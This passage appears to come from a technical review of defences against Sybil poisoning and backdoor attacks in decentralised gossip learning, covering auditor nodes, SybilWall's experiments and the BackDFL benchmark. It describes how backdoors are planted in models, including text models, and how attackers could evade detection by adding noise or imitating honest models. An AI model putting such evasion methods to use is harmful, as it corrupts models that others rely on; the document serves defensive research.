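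Traffic on the ten-class photographs barely rose, from 59.25 to 59.32 MB per round. Biswas and colleagues suggest that once a node has flagged a class, it should concentrate on that class and only spot-check the others. They estimate that this could cut the main overhead on the 200-class task by up to a factor of 100, but they have not tested it.

Pan and Tang reduce the work by having only some nodes check models. In their tests, four of the 20 nodes act as auditors. In each round, an auditor checks 90% of its neighbours, favouring those it trusts and those it has not checked recently. It feeds each model random inputs to see whether the model is unusually confident about one class, adds noise to the model's internal features to see how the predictions change, and looks for a few neurons with extreme activity. The auditor lowers its trust in neighbours that stand out from the rest, and leaves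 out those whose trust is too low.

The other nodes check nothing. When averaging, they give their own model a weight of 0.5, neighbouring auditors a total of 0.45, and all other neighbours a total of 0.05. If such a node has one auditor, three ordinary honest neighbours and one Sybil, the Sybil gets about 1% of the average, compared with 17% under plain averaging. Some of the protection therefore comes from giving little weight to all neighbours that aren't auditors, including honest ones.

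Pan and Tang compared placing auditors at random with choosing their positions. On scale-free networks, they chose well-connected nodes and bottlenecks that together cover as many neighbours as possible. On random-regular networks, where all nodes have the same number of links, they chose nodes based only on coverage. The table shows backdoor success with 30% of nodes malicious, averaged over three runs.

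| Task and network | No defence | Random auditors | Chosen auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical text, scale-free | 59.4% | 28.8% | 9.9% |
| Medical text, random-regular | 75.4% | 26.9% | 19.3% |
| Traffic signs, scale-free | 59.9% | 12.7% | 4.1% |
| Traffic signs, random-regular | 72.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% |

Choosing where to place auditors clearly helped on scale-free networks for the text task, and it also did much better than random placement with fewer attackers (3.1% against 24.3% when 10% of nodes were malicious). The evidence that placement helps on random-regular networks is weak. For traffic signs, random placement was slightly better with 10% of nodes malicious (4.1% against 4.9%) and with 20% (4.7% against 7.9%), but results varied between runs by more than these differences. Placement probably matters less on these networks because they have no hubs, and so no especially good positions.

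Accuracy on ordinary inputs was close to its undefended level on the text task and above it on traffic signs. FLAME, a defence that groups similar updates and ran at every honest node, held the attack to 7.1% on the random-regular text network, compared with 19.3% for chosen auditors, but its accuracy there was 62%, compared with 69%. Auditing also took less computing time than network-wide defences for DistilBERT. For the small traffic-sign model, training took most of the time under every method.

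A cap on connections sets a minimum number of auditors for a network. An auditor with eight neighbours covers nine nodes, including itself, so 99 honest nodes need at least 11 auditors. If each auditor has four neighbours, the minimum is 20.

In these tests, every auditor was honest and fewer than half of each auditor's neighbours were malicious. In an open network, a Sybil could volunteer as an auditor, and any ordinary node with no other auditor nearby would give it 45% of the weight in its average. On random-regular networks, nodes choose auditors by comparing how many uncovered neighbours each candidate reports, so a Sybil could exaggerate its count to be chosen. Auditing by a fifth of the nodes therefore saves work only if there is some other way to establish that those nodes are honest.

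## What the experiments on SybilWall found

In its 2023 evaluation, SybilWall largely contained label-flipping attacks but only slowed backdoor attacks, whose success kept rising over runs of 1,450 rounds. It also did better against many Sybils than against a few. Werthenbach and Pouwelse published the evaluation as Werthenbach's master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. They plot the results as curves, without tables of values, and mainly describe which settings did better or worse.

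### The setup

By default, 99 honest nodes train in a fixed random geometric network. Each has one attack edge (φ = 1) and at most eight neighbours. The gossip decay λ is 0.8, and a Dirichlet setting of 0.1 makes the data very uneven.

The four datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (greyscale images of clothing), SVHN (photos of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (colour photos in ten classes). The nodes train a single-layer classifier with 7,850 parameters on the first two datasets and the larger LeNet-5 on the other two.

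Werthenbach and Pouwelse average accuracy and attack success over all honest nodes, measuring both right after model averaging, before local training can weaken that round's poison. Their formula for backdoor success adds the trigger to every test picture, including those already in the target class, so a clean model would score roughly 10% rather than 0%.

| Experiment | Dataset | Settings compared |
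|---|---|---|
| Dataset and model | All four | Default settings |
| Other defences | FashionMNIST | SybilWall and five other rules, at φ = 1 and φ = 4 |
| Attack edge density | MNIST | φ from 0.1 to 2 |
| Data distribution | CIFAR-10 | An even split, and Dirichlet settings from 0.05 to 1 |
| Added filters | SVHN | SybilWall alone, or with a median, a weighted median or Krum |

### Label flipping and backdoors on four datasets

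SybilWall's accuracy was lowest on CIFAR-10, the hardest of the four datasets, but even there it nearly matched plain averaging on a server in the end. Label flipping generally worked better against LeNet-5 than against the single-layer classifier. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that this is because nodes often compare histories from different rounds, and those histories can differ more when the model has more parameters, which makes the Sybils look less alike.

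The experiment cannot confirm this explanation, because the larger model was always trained on the harder images. If the explanation is right, SybilWall may do worse on the models people now want to train, such as DistilBERT, which has about a thousand times as many parameters as LeNet-5.

The backdoor's success rose on all four datasets, and on most of them it took much longer to level off than accuracy did. Werthenbach and Pouwelse attribute the rise to the lack of honest data that could correct the error, so SybilWall has to rely entirely on detecting the Sybils.

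Even a small contribution from the attacker can add up over a run this long. Suppose the attacker supplies 0.1% of every honest node's average and training removes none of the backdoor. The backdoor would then reach half strength after about 690 rounds and 77% after 1,450. One would therefore expect a slow rise under a defence that cuts most of the Sybils' weight but not all of it.

### Comparison with other rules

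Werthenbach and Pouwelse compared SybilWall with plain averaging, FoolsGold, Krum, Multi-Krum and the median. At φ = 1, SybilWall had the highest accuracy of the six under label flipping and, like some of the others, stopped the attack. Under the backdoor attack, its accuracy was among the best, but the attack's success started low and then climbed. The median resisted well at this density, where it has only one Sybil neighbour per node to outvote.

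At φ = 4, most of the rules failed, but neither attack seemed to affect FoolsGold or SybilWall. SybilWall's forwarding adds little at this density, because every honest node already has four Sybil neighbours to compare.

Accuracy on ordinary pictures was a poor indicator of whether a backdoor attack had succeeded. Most rules were more accurate under the backdoor attack at φ = 4 than under label flipping, even where the backdoor was highly successful. Krum and Multi-Krum were even more accurate under the backdoor attack at φ = 4 than at φ = 1, which surprised Werthenbach and Pouwelse. This is possibly because Krum picks a single model. At φ = 1 that model would often come from one honest node with lopsided data, while at φ = 4 it would often be the Sybils' shared model, which may have classified ordinary pictures better.

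Werthenbach and Pouwelse conclude that SybilWall did not perform best in every test but was the only rule consistently among the best. This fairly summarises the results at the two densities they tried. But they did not run the other rules at densities below 1, where SybilWall is weakest, and they used the single-layer classifier, on which SybilWall tends to do best against label flipping.

The comparison with FoolsGold also doesn't isolate the effect of forwarding, because the two methods treat the node's own model differently as well. In a separate test on FashionMNIST, FoolsGold's performance depended heavily on the network, while SybilWall's was better and varied less. This fits the idea that forwarding helps nodes that have too few Sybil neighbours to compare, but running SybilWall with forwarding switched off would test this much more directly.

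### Why fewer Sybils did better

On MNIST, both attacks became less successful as the attack edge density rose from 0.1 to 2, while accuracy hardly changed. The attacker has ten attack edges and needs two Sybils at the lowest density, compared with 198 edges and 25 Sybils at the highest. With SybilWall, the smaller attack did more damage, although the larger one should do far more in an undefended network.

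The likely reason is that each extra Sybil adds a history that nodes can use to recognise the others. With 25 Sybils, a node can recognise its Sybil neighbour from any of 24 other histories, but with two it must rely on a single history, which may start far away and arrive late.

The result casts doubt on the assumption that poison from a sparse attack fades as it passes through honest nodes. Even if the attack at φ = 0.1 always worked at the ten nodes with a Sybil neighbour, they would add only about ten percentage points to the average. Any larger increase must come from honest nodes that received the poison from other honest nodes.

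Label flipping also became less successful as training went on. Werthenbach and Pouwelse attribute this to the forwarded histories, which accumulate over time and make Sybils easier to find. That is plausible, but honest nodes also get better at telling the two target classes apart as they train, which would have a similar effect.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest that SybilWall removes the attacker's reason for creating Sybils, but they acknowledge that it cannot stop a lone attacker. The experiments did not measure how much damage a lone attacker could do, because even the lowest density used two Sybils. The experiments also varied the number of Sybils and the number of attack edges together, so the results cannot separate the effect of having fewer Sybils from the effect of placing them farther apart.

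An attacker limited to one identity can still be dangerous, as Biswas and colleagues showed in an undefended 16-node test with a single malicious node. One identity would have less influence among 99 nodes, but with a cap of eight connections it could still poison eight of them directly every round.

### The effect of uneven data

On CIFAR-10, dividing the data more evenly among nodes raised accuracy and made label flipping less successful. Werthenbach and Pouwelse attribute this to more nodes having examples of the target classes and so being able to correct the flipped labels.

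If CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures per class are divided among 99 nodes using a Dirichlet distribution, a given class would be entirely missing from roughly 72% of the nodes at a setting of 0.05, 56% at the default of 0.1, and only 2% at a setting of 1. If an attacker trains the model to misclassify that class, more than half the nodes at the default setting would have no data of their own to correct the error.

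The backdoor's success showed no clear trend with how evenly the data were divided among nodes. This supports the view that honest data offer little protection against a hidden trigger. It also means that an operator cannot expect to weaken a backdoor by recruiting nodes with more varied data.

### Adding a median or Krum

Because SybilWall needs at least two similar Sybils, Werthenbach and Pouwelse tried adding rules that can also act against one. They changed the final averaging step in three ways, all tested on SVHN:

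- **Median:** the node takes the element-wise median of the half of the models that SybilWall scores highest.
- **Weighted median:** the node uses all the models, with SybilWall's scores as weights in the median.
- **Krum filter:** the node removes one model according to its Krum score and averages the rest.

All three made the attacks less successful than they were against SybilWall alone, which had the highest accuracy but the weakest protection. The weighted median gave the strongest protection but lowered accuracy considerably. The ordinary median kept attack success at a similar level and was much more accurate than the weighted median, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse consider it the most promising. The Krum filter's accuracy was close to that of SybilWall alone, but it gave the least protection of the three.

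The median complements SybilWall well. If four of a node's eight neighbours are near-identical Sybils, SybilWall gives those four a score of zero, so the top-scoring half contains only honest models. A lone Sybil may get a high score, but the honest models can then outweigh it in the median.

The median lowers accuracy because it tends to discard what only one neighbour has learned. Whether the protection is worth this loss depends on the application. For example, a wrong photo tag matters less than a planted error in a medical classifier.

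The description of the Krum filter may contain an error. As described, the filter removes the model with the lowest Krum score, which is the most typical model and the one Krum would choose. Fung and colleagues, whose work inspired the filter, removed the models with the worst scores. If the experiment used the filter as written, removing the outlier instead might give quite different results.

### Stopping once accuracy settles

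Accuracy usually levelled off well before the backdoor's success did, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse advise honest nodes to stop training once accuracy levels off. Further rounds bring almost no gain in accuracy and give the attacker more time.

Stopping early can even improve a model. Tertulino and colleagues ran federated training five times without attackers, holding back a tenth of each hospital's training records to decide when to stop. In all five runs, the model performed best on those records within the first five rounds. The models from those best rounds averaged 0.889 at ranking patients by risk, compared with 0.870 after 100 rounds. That system had a server, which makes it easy to pick one stopping point for everybody.

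This would be harder in gossip learning, where each node can measure accuracy only on its own data. With very uneven data, accuracy will level off much earlier at some nodes than at others. In synchronous gossip learning, a node that stops sending models also leaves its neighbours waiting. A system that learns from new data every week has no final round, so each new period of training gives the attacker another chance.

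Stopping also leaves any backdoor the models have already learned in place. The advice is sensible for a single training run with a clear end, but it limits the damage from SybilWall's weakness without fixing it.

### What the evaluation did not vary

Werthenbach and Pouwelse set the gossip decay to 0.8 and the cap on connections to eight in every experiment. The results therefore show how the two limits perform together, but not how much each contributes or whether other values would work better.

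Running SybilWall at several values of λ, and once without forwarding, would be simple and would show how far histories need to be forwarded. At λ = 0, a node is equally likely to forward any history in its database. At a very large λ, it forwards almost only its direct neighbours' histories, much like a hard cap of two hops.

The cap on connections is harder to test because it also affects each neighbour's weight and how fast honest knowledge spreads. A test would have to vary the cap separately for Sybils and honest nodes.

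The network's small size probably helped SybilWall. At φ = 1, only 103 other nodes lie beyond a node's eight neighbours, so the 2,400 histories forwarded to it in 300 rounds could include the history of each of those nodes about 23 times on average. In a network of 10,000 nodes, the same 2,400 messages could cover at most a quarter of the others. No nodes joined or left during the experiments either, so histories had time to build up.

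The Sybils were also easy to recognise. They all sent the same model, and none tried to avoid SybilWall's comparison beyond keeping its attack edges apart. Werthenbach and Pouwelse point out that an attacker could add random noise to weights that hardly affect the output. If two Sybils start from the same model and each adds its own noise, with a length σ times that of the model, their cosine similarity falls to about

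$$\frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}$$

Tertulino and colleagues used σ = 1 in the strongest version of their attack on FoolsGold, which gives the Sybils a similarity of 0.5. Less noise might be enough against SybilWall, which compares whole models. If honest neighbours have a similarity of 0.9, noise a third as long as the model would lower the Sybils' similarity to the same level. Each Sybil would have to reuse its own noise in every round, because fresh noise would largely cancel out in the running sum.

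Pan and Tang describe a different disguise, in which the attacker trains its model to point in the same direction as an honest one. They list FoolsGold among the defences this is meant to evade, but it is better suited to evading defences that favour models that agree with each other. Several Sybils that imitate the same honest node would also resemble one another, and FoolsGold and SybilWall penalise that similarity.

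### Later comparisons

Mosqueda González and colleagues judged SybilWall much more harshly after their 2025 spam-filter test, concluding that it "cannot effectively counter poisoning". MAB-RFL at least remained effective when all the Sybils sent the same model.

This conflicts with the 2023 results, but the two tests are hard to compare. A spam filter has only two classes, so flipping the labels reverses the whole task, whereas label flipping in the 2023 tests confused two classes out of ten. The paper also does not state which network or gossip decay SybilWall used, and both affect whether a node receives a second Sybil's history. The result is a reason to doubt that SybilWall works on other tasks without adjustment, but it does not establish why SybilWall failed.

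The 2026 evaluations do not include SybilWall. Biswas and colleagues compared ARGUS with Multi-Krum and two other defences, and Pan and Tang compared their auditors with four others. BackDFL, the August 2026 benchmark by Bouchiha and colleagues, covers 13 defences, but not SybilWall or FoolsGold.

BackDFL does include several defences that compare models with one another. In its main test, three of 20 nodes attacked from round 30 to round 60, and each node had ten neighbours. The attacks were Neurotoxin and two newer ones, A3FL and IBA, which optimise their triggers to get past defences. The table gives attack success at the worst-hit honest node, averaged over the three attacks. ABALANCE is BackDFL's own version of BALANCE, with a threshold that adapts to the models a node receives.

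| Defence | Traffic signs, even data | Traffic signs, uneven data | CIFAR-10, even data | CIFAR-10, uneven data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 5% | 82% | 42% | 59% |
| MMAD | 15% | 81% | 34% | 52% |
| DFL-Dual | 5% | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| FLAME | 8% | 37% | 47% | 52% |
| Trimmed mean | 40% | 39% | 40% | 52% |
| ABALANCE | 6% | 18% | 52% | 63% |

Multi-Krum, MMAD and DFL-Dual, which rely on honest models being similar or forming tight groups, lost the most protection when the data became uneven. On traffic signs, Multi-Krum went from almost complete protection to almost none. Bouchiha and colleagues explain that honest models naturally differ when data is uneven, so similarity no longer indicates that a model is honest.

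SybilWall may not fail in the same way. The defences in the table favour models that are similar, while SybilWall penalises them, so Sybils should stand out more when honest nodes differ more. SybilWall's tests used even more uneven data than BackDFL's, with a Dirichlet setting of 0.1 rather than 0.5. But the attackers in BackDFL are ordinary nodes with their own data, and their models may not be similar enough for SybilWall to catch.

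The benchmark's results on attack strength raise more doubt about SybilWall. With uneven data, the average success rate across all 13 defences was 35% for Neurotoxin, 52% for A3FL and 74% for IBA. On CIFAR-10, IBA's success rate was above 67% against every defence, even with evenly divided data. Bouchiha and colleagues found that these attacks were generally more effective than backdoors with fixed triggers, the kind used to test SybilWall.

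Stopping when accuracy settles might also be too late against such an attack, since IBA needed only 30 rounds. A SybilWall node that trusts all eight of its neighbours also gives its own model only a ninth of the weight, compared with half in BackDFL, so any Sybil it fails to recognise can have more influence.
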